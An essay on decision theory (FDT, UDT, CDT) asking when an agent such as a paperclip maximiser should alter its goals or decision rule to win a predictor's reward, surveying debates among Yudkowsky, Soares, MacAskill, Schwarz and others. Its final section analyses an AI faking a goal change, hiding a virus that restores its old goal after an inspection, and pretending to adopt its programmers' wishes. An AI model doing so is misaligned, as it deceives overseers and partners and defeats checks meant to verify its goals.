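The argument for making paperclips fails if Omega always makes the offer to the agent that wants paperweights, rather than choosing an agent at random. That agent can make either 1,000,000 paperclips and no paperweights, or 1,000 paperweights. The paperclip maximiser never gets to choose, so it can't give anything in return. A policy of helping it would therefore lead to fewer paperweights, even if the paperweight agent chose that policy before Omega made the offer.

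Going back further, to a time when the agent's goal was still undecided, doesn't rescue the argument, because a UDT agent sets aside what it has learned about the world, not what it wants. It rates every policy by its present utility function, which gives no value to paperclips. The argument needs only a small chance that Omega will make the offer to the other agent. With these numbers, any chance above about 0.1% is enough. If the chance is zero, neither UDT nor FDT gives the agent any reason to serve a goal it doesn't have.

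### When FDT and UDT disagree

*Lucky Omega Problem*, a post from an online discussion of decision theory, describes a case in which the two theories seem to give different advice. A programmer submits a program to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma on his behalf. Omega picks the program's opponent, X, at random from an enormous list of programs. Omega truthfully tells the programmer's program whether X is an exact copy of it, but always tells X "yes". The programmer has submitted a general-purpose agent that tries to get him the highest payoff, and this agent hears "yes".

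An agent that hears "yes" is much more likely to be X than to be the player, because X always hears it and the player almost never does. According to the post, an FDT agent reasons that its function certainly determines what X does and may also determine what the player does. The programmer gains if X cooperates, so the agent cooperates. A UDT agent considers which program would have been best for the programmer to submit. Against any given X, the best program is one that never cooperates, so the agent doesn't cooperate.

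The theories disagree about whether a coincidental match between two programs should count. In a comment on the post, one reader attributed the disagreement to whether the agent should use its beliefs from before or after it hears "yes", and thought this choice "just totally up for grabs". The same reader would probably pay in a counterfactual mugging that used a difficult mathematical fact instead of a coin, out of loyalty to the earlier self who did not know the answer, but would not pay if the fact were as simple as 1 + 1 = 2. Another reader thought that UDT was right and saw nothing odd about its advice.

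Such luck would matter to an agent considering a change of goal if Omega had filled the warehouse based on the output of a randomly chosen program that happened to match the agent's. When Omega deliberately models the agent, FDT and UDT both advise the change.

### Is it fair to pay for a goal?

According to Yudkowsky, causal decision theorists see no difference between Newcomb's problem and a superintelligence that rewards people for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the reward in Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on how or why a player takes one box, as long as she does so predictably. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival. A predictor that scanned an agent's brain and punished it for following CDT would be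 unfair, as would one that rewarded an agent for choosing alphabetically. They argue that an agent has some control over what it does, but perhaps not over which decision procedure it has.

By this standard, whether an offer that depends on an agent's goals is fair depends partly on whether the agent can change those goals. The staples offer looks unfair because Omega rewards what an agent wants, regardless of how it behaves, but a paperclip maximiser that can edit its own code has some control over what it wants. Among agents that all start out wanting paperclips and can all edit themselves reliably, the prize depends only on whether each chooses to change. A similar offer to a person who can't stop loving chess would reward something she can't control.

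This answer creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky and Soares, because an agent that can rewrite its goals can presumably rewrite its decision procedure too. One of their examples of an unfair problem is a mind reader who pays a million dollars to anyone who follows EDT. But if paying agents for having a goal is fair when they can choose their goals, then paying them for using a decision procedure is fair when they can choose that. An FDT agent that learned of the mind reader in time would do best to turn itself into an EDT agent. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares criticize CDT for advising agents to stop using it, and claim that, as far as they know, FDT never gives such advice in fair problems. They could avoid this result by calling both offers unfair, but then their claim that FDT does best in fair problems would not cover the staples offer.

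They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. In one of their examples, someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent is always punished, while agents that follow other theories may not be. The game seems rigged against the FDT agent, even though the punishment depends only on what each agent does.

Schwarz (2018) raises a further problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which grew out of his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. To say that an outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour, we must first decide what kind of dependence counts. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the player's winnings also depend on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control. On that view, the staples offer is fair if Omega scans the agent after the choice, but not if it filled the warehouse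 yesterday. An evidential theorist will count a different set of problems as fair and find that EDT does best in them. Schwarz thinks FDT agents may do better in many fair problems on some reading of "fair", but that such a reading would be tailored to FDT.

An unfair offer can be worth accepting. Fairness is meant for comparing decision theories, and an agent that learns of an unfair offer before Omega makes its prediction can still compare the prize with what it would give up.

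### The bomb in the open box

The best-known objection to FDT concerns cases in which the agent can see that following its policy will harm it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) describes the last person in the universe, who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, which makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. It left a note saying that it expected her to take the right box.

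FDT advises her to take the left box. If her procedure returned "left", the simulation would have returned "left" too, there would have been no bomb, and she would have saved $100. FDT violates a principle MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each act would bring should choose the act that brings the most utility. He thinks any plausible theory must satisfy this principle.

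A change of goal can have the same feature. Suppose Omega filled the glass-walled warehouse only if it foresaw that the agent would change its goal on finding the warehouse *empty*. Changing the goal when the warehouse is empty and keeping it when the warehouse is full is worth 0.99 × 11,000 = 10,890 paperclips, while never changing it is worth 1,100, so FDT recommends the first policy. But one time in a hundred, Omega wrongly leaves the warehouse empty. The agent then gives up its goal and all the paperclips it could have made, and gets nothing in return.

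The researcher Abram Demski defended this kind of choice in a reply to MacAskill. He said UDT has a clear standard of success, which is expected utility calculated with the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything. He argued that it is legitimate to count outcomes other than the bomb because the story itself implies they were nearly certain. Demski thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across that whole process. By this standard, the policy of taking the left box saves $100 almost every time and kills the agent once in a trillion trillion times.

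MacAskill had anticipated this standard and offered a counterexample. Someone initially expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and finds she prefers hummus. He said that, judged by her earlier beliefs, she should choose avocado. Demski answered that a policy can respond to what she learns. The best policy from the start was to choose whichever sandwich she turned out to prefer, so under UDT she should choose hummus. This answer resolves the sandwich case but not the bomb case, where the best policy in advance still requires an act that the agent can see is disastrous. Another reader pointed out that if the simulated woman saw no bomb, a real woman who sees one knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and under UDT she should take the right box.

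### When do two things compute the same function?

FDT's advice on the staples offer depends on whether Omega modelled the agent's choice or read a trait, and MacAskill doubts that one can draw this distinction. A predictor could do better than chance in Newcomb's problem by knowing only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. It would not be running anything like the player's decision procedure, so FDT would apparently advise her to take both boxes. Demski suggested accepting this result. MacAskill thinks it removes much of the motivation for FDT, since the appeal of taking one box did not seem to depend on how the predictor worked.

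He also imagines a series of cases running from a simple physical cause, like a lesion, to a full simulation of the agent. Each case differs only slightly from the one before, but FDT's advice must flip at some point. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for dependence that weakens as the predictor's model gets worse. If dependence comes in degrees, a sudden change in advice is no stranger than the change at 55% accuracy when Omega scans the agent. But they give no way to measure dependence, and MacAskill asks whether a crude predictor has the right kind at all.

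His most fundamental objection is that there may be no fact about which function a physical process computes. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means the same thing on both, the foreign calculator gives the negative of each of our answers. If it means the opposite, the two calculators give the same answers in different notation. He thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is right.

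The paperclip and paperweight agents raise this problem. They choose differently if we describe their outputs as "make paperclips" and "make paperweights", but alike if we describe both outputs as "make what the other wants". The exchange that brings each goal an expected 500,000 seems to rely on the second description. Demski's general reply is that other theories face such problems too. EDT, for example, has trouble with programs that can prove in advance what they will do.

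Schwarz objects to having the agent imagine its function returning something else. A function that returns "keep" for a given input must do so as a matter of logic, so the agent has to imagine a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians do this when they prove that there is no largest prime, but they then accept everything that follows from the assumption, including contradictions. If FDT agents did the same, they could conclude that the box would be empty, would contain a million dollars and would contain a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such reasoning. They reply that people reason sensibly about unproved conjectures without knowing which ones are false, and that an FDT agent has to answer only a narrow question about how a predictor would have responded. Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't just suppose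 that it is the kind of agent that makes a certain choice, which involves no impossibility.

### Do FDT agents really do better?

Schwarz gives an example in which he thinks FDT makes an agent's life worse. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man himself would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT advises him to have children, which makes him miserable. A CDT agent would have no children and be content.

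Readers of his post replied that the comparison is uneven, because remaining childless threatens the FDT agent's existence but not the CDT agent's. They also objected that the father can't have faced quite the same choice if his own existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answered that he had required only that the man have reason to believe it was the same choice. He added that he would need to see FDT properly applied to the case before changing his mind. Applying it properly is hard while the theory lacks an exact account of dependence.

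He accepts that selfish FDT agents may do better over a lifetime than selfish CDT agents in a world like ours, partly because people who can predict them will be less inclined to threaten them. But he proposes getting the same benefits by changing what a CDT agent wants. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, twins each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses. If she cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, she compares their combined sentences. If her twin stays silent, the total is two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is ten years either way. So she has no reason to confess, even though she still follows CDT.

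Schwarz in effect recommends changing the agent's goal, while FDT recommends changing how it decides. The results differ for the paperclip and paperweight agents. If both agents used CDT and came to value the two goods equally, each would be willing to make 1,000,000 of either, and the expected yield by each original goal would again be 500,000. But with the randomness removed, the agent that used to want only paperweights would still make 1,000,000 paperclips, because it now wants them. By its original goal, it would have given up 1,000 paperweights and gained nothing. An agent that had kept its goal and followed the best policy would have made the paperweights. One reader objected more generally that Schwarz's proposal abandons the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategies.

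CDT also has difficulties with agents that reason alike, even without a predictor. In reply to another reader, Schwarz considered three pilots who have the same information and steer an aircraft by majority vote. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray has damaged one of them, in which case they should divert to the nearest airport. One pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which would probably mean that something has gone wrong. CDT therefore seems to imply that every pilot should vote to divert, so the flight never reaches its destination. Schwarz, who generally defends CDT, called this perplexing.

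### The dispute since 2020

Schwarz refereed the original paper for a journal that rejected it, but a later statement of the theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*. It presents new counterexamples to both EDT and CDT, including one in which CDT's dominance reasoning rules out the best act.

In 2026, the debate was still largely about the same two complaints. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June post, argues that FDT is too underspecified to give real advice, and that the advice its supporters draw from it is extremely implausible. It also argues that a decision theory should say which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. A critic replied that this requirement settles the argument by definition.

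*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, published the following month, proposes a way out of what it calls an impasse. It suggests that the theories developed on the forum LessWrong, including FDT, have a different aim from academic decision theory and should be understood as theories of commitment.

MacAskill's own alternative is similar in that it uses CDT to assess dispositions as well as acts, so it can be right to become someone who cooperates even though each act of cooperation is wrong. For the staples offer, this gives the same advice as ordinary CDT, which is to prepare before Omega makes its prediction or else keep the goal. An FDT agent would change its goal this morning even without having prepared, provided that Omega had modelled its choice.

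## The smallest change that wins the reward

An agent has good reason to give up its goal for a prize only if nothing less drastic would win that prize. Suppose Omega makes the paperclip maximiser one of two offers, each worth 10,000 paperclips. In the staples offer, described earlier, Omega gives the reward if the agent wants staples for their own sake. In the factory offer, Omega gives the reward if it predicts that the agent will turn its next delivery of wire into staples.

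The agent hears the offer on Sunday. Omega examines the agent on Monday, with 99% accuracy, and delivers any prize on Tuesday. On Wednesday, enough wire arrives to make 1,000 paperclips or 1,000 staples. The table lists the agent's options on Sunday, from least to most drastic.

| Step | What it changes | Does it win the factory offer? | Does it win the staples offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to act as if it wanted staples | Nothing | Only if its present goal still favours staples on Wednesday | No |
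| Resolve to make staples | Its plans | Only if the resolution holds | No |
| Bind itself to make staples | The choices it will have | Yes | No |
| Change its decision rule | How it chooses | Yes, with a suitable rule | No, though the new rule may lead it to change its goal |
| Add a liking for staples | Part of its goal | Yes, if the liking is strong enough | Yes, if Omega accepts a mixed goal |
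| Build a successor that wants staples | Who acts | Yes, if the successor gets the wire and Omega counts what it makes | Only if Omega counts the successor |
| Replace its goal | All of its goal | Yes | Yes |

### Acting as if it had the other goal

Bostrom remarked that an EDT agent with reason to adopt the goal of helping distant agents like itself could instead keep its goals unchanged and choose "in each instant" to act as if it had the new one. Each helpful act is already good news about what the distant agents are doing, so adopting the goal adds nothing.

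This works only if the agent's own goal favours the act every time it chooses. An EDT agent can see on Wednesday whether the prize has come, so making staples would give it no further evidence about Omega's prediction. It therefore makes paperclips, and Omega will probably have predicted that. If Omega hid the prize until Thursday, making staples on Wednesday would still be evidence that the prize had come. The EDT agent would then make staples, because it would expect 9,900 paperclips if it did and 1,100 if it made paperclips instead. A CDT agent would make staples only if Omega waited until Thursday and based the reward on the staples actually made, because making them would then cause the reward. An agent following FDT or UDT would make staples even after seeing the prize, provided that Omega had modelled its choice, so it never needs more than this first step to win the factory offer.

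Under the staples offer, an agent can't win the reward by acting as if it wanted staples, whatever decision theory it follows. It could make nothing but staples for the rest of its existence and still want only paperclips, and Omega's scan would almost certainly show this. Acting as if it cared would also fail in Bostrom's own case if the distant agents wanted someone to care about them for their own sake. Similarly, someone who wants a friend may not be satisfied with a person who does everything a friend would do but has another motive.

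### Whether a resolution holds

The agent could resolve on Sunday to make staples if the prize arrives. Suppose Omega believes it and delivers the 10,000 paperclips. On Wednesday the agent will have 10,000 if it keeps its resolution and 11,000 if it breaks it. If the agent would reconsider then and pick the larger number, Omega can foresee this on Monday, and the agent wins nothing. As in the toxin puzzle, the agent may not even be able to form the resolution.

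Parfit and the philosopher David Gauthier disagreed for years about whether a rational agent would reconsider. Gauthier assumed that rational people maximise their own expected utility. He noticed that someone who does this act by act gets left out of useful agreements, because others can't trust her to keep them. She would do better as what he called a constrained maximiser, who keeps mutually beneficial agreements and otherwise pursues her own interests. The constrained maximiser gains from being offered these agreements, not from keeping them. Gauthier argued that if it is rational to acquire this disposition, it is also rational to act on it, even when she knows that the act is worse for her.

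Parfit denied that an act must be rational if it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagined two people on a desert island, one of whom has a bomb and reliably carries out his threats. He uses these threats to make the other work for him. The victim could free himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats, since threatening him would then be pointless. Parfit agreed that becoming such a person would be rational. But if the bomber threatened him anyway, ignoring the threat would kill them both, and Parfit thought that ignoring it would be irrational.

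Gauthier later narrowed his claim. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that a rational person drops an intention when she expects carrying it out to make her life go worse than if she had never had it. By this test, the man on the island should give in to the threat, because he would have been better off as a living servant. The hitchhiker's payment to the driver who rescued him passes the test, since he is still better off than if he had never meant to pay. Keeping the resolution on Wednesday also passes, because the agent ends up with 10,000 paperclips and would probably have had only its own 1,000 without the resolution.

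The remaining disagreement is about plans that have worked. Parfit (2001) returned to it in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* because his earlier arguments had not convinced Gauthier. He argued that a reason to become disposed to do something need not be a reason to do it. Similarly, if someone paid you to believe a falsehood, you would have a reason to acquire the belief, but it would still be false.

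Even if Gauthier is right that an act is rational when it comes from the best disposition to have, there is also a difficulty about timing. On Sunday the best disposition is to make staples. By Wednesday the prize is in the warehouse, and the best disposition to have from then on is to make paperclips. Gauthier needs a reason why Sunday's best disposition should determine what is rational on Wednesday. One suggestion in the debate over the toxin puzzle is that forming an intention amounts to making oneself a promise. Levy replies that an intention creates no promise that a person is obliged to keep.

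Omega can give the reward without deciding whether Gauthier or Parfit is right, because it only needs to know what the agent will do. An agent that reasons as Gauthier recommends can win the factory offer by making a resolution, but one that reasons as Parfit describes needs something firmer than a resolution. Parfit would agree that this agent has reason to get it.

### Binding the later act

On Sunday the agent could program its machines to make staples on Wednesday and lock itself out of the controls. Or it could leave 2,000 paperclips with a third party who will destroy them if it makes paperclips from the new wire. If it broke its word, it would gain 1,000 paperclips but lose 2,000. Either way, its goal and decision theory stay the same. Even a CDT agent will take such a step, because it acts before Omega makes the prediction.

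Binding can be too rigid. One time in a hundred, Omega will deliver nothing because it wrongly predicts paperclips, and machines that make staples regardless will waste the wire. The agent can avoid this by having the machines check the warehouse for the prize first, provided that Omega's terms concern only what the agent would do after receiving it.

Some agents cannot bind themselves, and philosophers disagree about whether this inability is a defect in their rationality. Schwarz reports that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne concluded that an ideally rational agent must be able to bind itself. Christopher Meacham compared this with the claim that an ideally rational agent must be able to choose at random, which he thought clearly false. Schwarz accepts the claim about randomising and is somewhat sympathetic to the one about binding.

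Locking the machines does not help the agent under the staples offer, because a paperclip maximiser locked out of its own factory still wants paperclips. Some behaviour-conditional offers also rule out binding; Kavka's billionaire, for example, forbids it by contract.

### Changing the decision rule

An agent that expects many offers may not want to build a new lock for each one. It could instead change how it chooses.

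Some CDT agents could win without a new rule if they were unsure whether they were real or simulated. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a player of Newcomb's problem who thinks she might be in a simulation the predictor is running to find out what she will do. If she is, her choice causes the real opaque box to be full or empty, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 more than taking both. If she isn't, taking both is worth $1,000 more. A CDT agent who cares about the money the real player gets will therefore take one box whenever she puts the chance that she is in the simulation above about 0.1%. In the factory offer, where the prize is only ten times what the agent would give up, the chance would have to be above about 9%.

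A CDT agent that is sure it isn't in a simulation needs a different rule, and Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, work out which one it would choose. In their example, a CDT agent is about to be copied and will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 3. Before the copying, the agent would choose to rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the rewrite and each will get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, each agent's rewrite affects only itself. Cooperating would then lower its payoff by 1 whatever the other did, so it would reject the same rewrite.

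The agent's preferences are the same at both times, but its view of what it can affect has changed. A CDT agent that foresees this change will want to prevent it. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent would rewrite itself to choose, from then on, whatever would have been best according to the causal reasoning available at the time of the rewrite. This rule does well in every Newcomblike problem that begins after the rewrite and badly in those that began before it.

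Arbital's *Son of CDT* gives that name to the agent that a CDT agent would write to replace itself. Son of CDT takes one box if Omega examined Son of CDT itself, but takes both if Omega examined the original CDT agent and predicted its successor. Any further agents that Son of CDT creates will also treat the moment when the CDT agent wrote Son of CDT as special.

The outcome depends on whether the rewrite causally affects the prediction, and the date of the prediction alone does not settle that. Suppose Omega copies the agent's code on Saturday, the agent rewrites itself on Sunday, and Omega uses Saturday's copy to make its prediction on Monday. The rewrite cannot alter that copy, so under its new rule the agent makes paperclips on Wednesday and can expect 1,100 of them. If Omega instead reads the new code on Monday, the agent makes staples under the same rule and can expect 9,900 paperclips.

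Soares and Fallenstein show how this gap could cost an agent money in a case they call retro blackmail. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy trading agent's original code and a virus that, if released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent learns all this while it can still rewrite itself. If the researcher could see from the original code that the agent would make itself refuse, the researcher would leave it alone. But a CDT agent reasons that rewriting itself can't affect a prediction based on the old copy. If the virus is going to be released anyway, refusing will cost at least $150 million and paying only $100 million, so the agent leaves itself able to pay. It might even spend $49 million to stop someone from making it refuse.

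A CDT agent that chose whole policies instead of single acts would still have this problem. It would refuse to pay in an ordinary blackmail case but would pay in the retro version, because it would still treat the old copy's behaviour as independent of its own. On the AI Alignment Forum, the commenter dxu complains that a CDT agent therefore has no real way to repair itself. A convinced causal theorist can answer that there is nothing to repair, because the agent is right that it can't change the old copy. Still, developers may well keep an agent's original code, so early copies could matter more than Newcomb's problem suggests.

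The rule also assumes that rewards depend on what agents do. A CDT agent that mostly expected to meet the superintelligence from the Alphabetical Box would do better to make itself choose alphabetically. No decision rule is enough by itself to win the staples offer, since an agent can follow any decision rule and still want only paperclips.

### Adding a term to the utility function

An agent facing Newcomb's problem can get the same result by changing its goal instead of its decision theory. Suppose that before Omega makes its prediction, a CDT agent makes itself dislike taking the transparent box as much as losing $1,500. Taking that box would still bring $1,000, so leaving it is now better by $500 whether the opaque box is full or empty. One-boxing therefore dominates, and the agent takes one box for purely causal reasons. Omega foresees this, so the change raises the agent's expected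 winnings, which were its original goal, from $11,000 to $990,000, and the agent never suffers the displeasure.

The dislike has to outweigh the money in the transparent box. With $1,000 in the box, an agent with a dislike worth $900 would still take both boxes. A dislike worth $1,500 would be enough, but it would fail if Omega put in $2,000. The dislike should also be narrow, because an agent that disliked every gain of $1,000 would keep turning down such gains for the rest of its life. After Omega has made its prediction, a CDT agent has no reason to add the dislike, since doing so would only cost it $1,000.

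The factory offer requires the agent to value staples more than the staples offer does. To win the factory offer, the agent must actually make staples on Wednesday, so it has to value each staple from that wire slightly more than a paperclip. Because it still wants paperclips, it won't melt the prize, and it can go back to making paperclips when the next wire arrives. If Omega accepts a mixed goal, the agent can win the staples offer by valuing staples at all. An agent that values a staple at two-thirds of a paperclip would win the staples offer but fail the factory offer, because it would use all its wire for paperclips.

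Schwarz, who would rather change what a CDT agent wants than replace CDT, gives an example involving blackmail. Stormy knows about an indiscretion of Donald's. If he refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, his indiscretion comes out too, and both of them suffer. She knows he would lose less by paying, so she blackmails him. But if Donald were so proud that he would rather expose them both than pay, refusing would be rational for him, and she would have no reason to try. Schwarz admits that the CDT agent he would build, which cares about what happens to others, would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He thinks this hardly matters, because the situation practically never comes up. If it did, the dislike of the transparent box would lead the agent to take only the opaque one.

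### Terms that help in bargaining

The AI that promises Alice a reward for being nice faces the same difficulty as the hitchhiker. Suppose that her being nice is worth 500 paperclips to the AI and the reward takes 100. Once she has been nice, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward. She can predict that it won't, so she is mean and both lose. If the AI visibly makes itself dislike breaking such promises more than it dislikes losing 100 paperclips, she can believe it, and the AI ends up 400 paperclips ahead. Miller and colleagues give a matching case in which the AI threatens to punish Alice for being mean. Carrying out the punishment would use up resources and gain the AI nothing afterwards, so it needs to dislike leaving its threats unfulfilled.

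An AI that will meet many Alices might expect its reputation to be enough, but Miller and colleagues doubt that it always is. The gain from one large betrayal may exceed the value of a good reputation. The power to edit its own goals also makes an AI's reputation less valuable, because after cheating someone it can regain the trust of others by giving itself a dislike of cheating. Others may also come to expect the change. Miller and colleagues compare this with a spell that visibly forces whoever casts it to tell the truth. Once everyone can cast it before a trial or a first date, anyone who doesn't will look dishonest.

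It would be a mistake, though, for the AI to make itself unable to lie about anything. Miller and colleagues imagine that it must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the fields if it can't tell which it faces. An AI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. The attacker then destroys the castle half the time. If the AI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its announcements and always raids. Suppose the AI loses 100 points if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. It then loses 50 points on average if it can't lie, but only 20 if it can. A dislike of breaking promises would have won Alice's trust without this disadvantage.

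Blackmail is harder to cover with a single term. A visible dislike of giving in will deter blackmailers, but the AI has to specify what counts as giving in. Miller and colleagues ask how a blackmailer's demand differs from a barista's demand for $3.95 before handing over a latte. A badly defined term might stop the AI from paying an enemy to become an ally, which could be a good bargain.

In their game with $100 to divide, a new preference can benefit each agent that acquires it and still leave all of them worse off. Players who refuse to take less than $80 earn more than ordinary players until 60% of players are stubborn in this way. At that point, a stubborn player gets $80 from the 40% of opponents who are ordinary and nothing from the rest, for an average of $32. An ordinary player also averages $32, getting $50 from other ordinary players and $20 from stubborn ones. If nobody had acquired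 the preference, everyone would have averaged $50.

### Surrogate goals

An agent can limit the damage from threats that get carried out by adopting a surrogate goal, a new concern meant to make threats target something its original goal doesn't value. Suppose an enemy might threaten to melt 4,000 paperclips unless the agent hands over 1,000. The agent could visibly start to care about a certain rock, so that it would mind the rock being painted blue as much as losing 4,000 paperclips. If painting the rock is easier than melting the paperclips, the enemy will threaten to do that instead. If the agent then refuses and the enemy carries out the threat, the rock will be painted blue but the agent will keep all its paperclips.

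With the surrogate, the agent still loses 1,000 paperclips if it gives in. The surrogate may also attract more threats, if enemies who could never have reached the paperclips can easily paint a rock. A dislike of giving in, by contrast, discourages threats but leaves the paperclips exposed if an enemy carries one out.

The green paperclips that Miller and colleagues describe go further, because the agent's original goal values what its enemies make to hurt it. These enemies want to do harm whether or not they can gain anything by threatening the agent. The plan has a drawback that a surrogate unrelated to paperclips might avoid. Once green paperclips are terrible for the agent, it will use its own wire and time to prevent them, and it may destroy those it finds. By its original goal, the change helps only if its enemies make more green paperclips than it destroys and prevents, by enough to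 make up for the resources it spends.

An agent might not need to care about the rock. Its enemies are interested in how it will respond to threats, so it could bind itself to treat a threat to the rock exactly as it would treat a threat to 4,000 paperclips. This should satisfy an enemy that only wants payment, but an enemy that wants the agent to suffer by its own standards would need to see a real change of goal.

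### What economists found about chosen preferences

Economists have studied a similar question about people, whose preferences may come from evolution, upbringing or choice. Their models distinguish what a person wants from her material payoffs. People act on their preferences, and the preferences that bring higher material payoffs spread. None of the three works below involves a perfect predictor, so the main variable is how much others can see of a person's preferences.

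Robert Frank's *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?* (1987) considers people who would feel bad about cheating a partner. If everyone can recognise them, they work with each other and prosper, while cheats have only other cheats to work with. If nobody can recognise them, cheats exploit them and take over. If outward signs such as a blush are only partly reliable, both kinds can coexist.

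The cost of inspecting partners can also keep both honest people and cheats in a population. Suppose that two honest partners earn 50 each and two cheats earn 20 each, while a cheat with an honest partner earns 70 and leaves the partner nothing. Inspecting a partner reveals everything but costs 5. An honest person who inspects can always find an honest partner and earn 45. If more than 90% of people are honest, she does better to trust whoever she meets, and cheats then thrive. Once cheats exceed 10% of the population, inspection becomes worthwhile again and the cheats do badly.

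Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari (1992) developed the approach in which people act rationally on their preferences, and evolution selects the preferences that bring material success. They found that a taste for reciprocating, which can lead someone to retaliate even when it leaves her worse off, may survive when others can see that she has it and treat her more carefully.

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya allowed players to have any preferences over a game's outcomes and varied the chance that players observe each other's preferences. When players always observe them, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other behaviour shared by all players would earn them more. When players never observe them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, in which nobody could earn more by changing only her own behaviour. Preferences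 may then still differ from material payoffs, but the difference brings no advantage in bargaining. For outcomes in which nobody randomises, these results mostly hold when players almost always or almost never observe each other's preferences, except that even a slight chance of observation can destabilise some inefficient outcomes that would be stable without it.

The $100 game helps show why visible preferences can push a population away from waste. Suppose that 60% of players insist on $80, and a new kind of player appears that demands $80 from ordinary players, accepts $20 from stubborn ones and splits evenly with its own kind. While it is rare, it averages 0.4 × $80 + 0.6 × $20 = $44, compared with $32 for everyone else, because it adjusts its demands to what it can see of its opponent.

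For an agent considering an offer, these models support Miller and colleagues' condition for changing a utility function, which is that others must be able to observe it at least partly. They don't show that the new preference must be a final goal. The partners in Frank's model want to know whether someone will cheat, so they would welcome a person who could bind herself never to cheat as much as one with a conscience. People may need consciences largely because they are bad at binding themselves.

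### Building a successor or replacing the goal

The agent could also keep its own goal and build another agent that wants staples. If Omega only wants lovers of staples to exist, a tiny program with no factory or wire would be enough. Suppose that building it uses enough material for ten paperclips. The agent can then expect 9,900 paperclips from Omega and make 990 more, or 10,890 in total, whereas replacing its own goal would bring it only 9,900.

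Omega may require that the agent that wants staples on Monday be the same one it spoke to on Sunday. The paperclip maximiser might then have to give its successor its factory and memories and shut itself down, which would hardly differ from changing its own goal. It is not obvious how Omega should count agents. Bostrom suggests that for software that can copy itself and swap memories, it may sometimes be better to tell agents apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. By that standard, no agent could win the staples offer by replacing its goal, because the agent that wants staples would be a new one. The offer makes sense only if Omega identifies the agent by something else, such as its hardware or history.

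In the remaining case, Omega will pay only this agent, and only if it wants staples and nothing else, so the agent has to replace its goal or refuse. It may still have some choice about the new goal. Wanting as many staples as possible would give it a reason to use all its wire, and the prize as well, for staples. Wanting at least 32 staples to exist may not be much safer, even though that many already do. Bostrom argues that an agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might never stop acquiring resources, because it could always use them to check its count again. If it had nothing better to do with them, even a minute gain in certainty would be worth having. Similarly, an agent that wanted only 32 staples might melt down 10,000 paperclips to build better instruments for counting staples.

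## What can go wrong after the goal has changed

After an agent replaces its goal, its factory, wire and prize are controlled by an agent that wants something else. Judged by its old goal, the agent would do better if the change were fake or temporary. If the change lasts, the agent will judge later proposals from other predictors, partners and enemies by its new goal.

### Fake changes and hidden switches

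An agent that has changed its goal will sometimes do things that are worse by its old one, so Miller and colleagues conclude that an agent would rather convince others that it had changed than actually change. Suppose the paperclip maximiser can disguise its goal, so that Omega's scan mistakes it for an agent that values staples with probability q. It still makes its own 1,000 paperclips, so it can expect 1,000 + 10,000q paperclips in total. A real change is worth 9,900, so faking is better if the disguise works more than 89% of the time.

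In one story, an AI considers only pretending to adopt its programmers' wishes as half of its goal. It decides to adopt them for real because, at its current level of intelligence, it would probably be caught pretending. A more intelligent AI might have chosen to pretend, so others have more reason to doubt an announced change of goal when the agent is very capable.

The agent could also really change its goal, but arrange beforehand for the old one to return. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might hide a virus near its own code that would restore the old goal later. If the virus acted an hour after the noon scan, the agent would want staples at noon and be making paperclips again by one o'clock. It could then expect the 10,900 paperclips that it can't get just by planning to change back. The reversal would happen against its will, so the agent must hide the virus from its future self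 as well as from everyone else.

An Omega that only wants lovers of staples to exist at noon would still get what it wants, but a partner in an alliance would not. Miller and colleagues expect partners to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and many AIs to want to supply it, for example by adopting utility functions that others can easily check in the AIs' code. But a program that inspected an AI's code and revealed only its utility function could miss the virus, which need not be part of that function. Partners would have to inspect everything that could alter the goal later, so the AI would have to give up more privacy.

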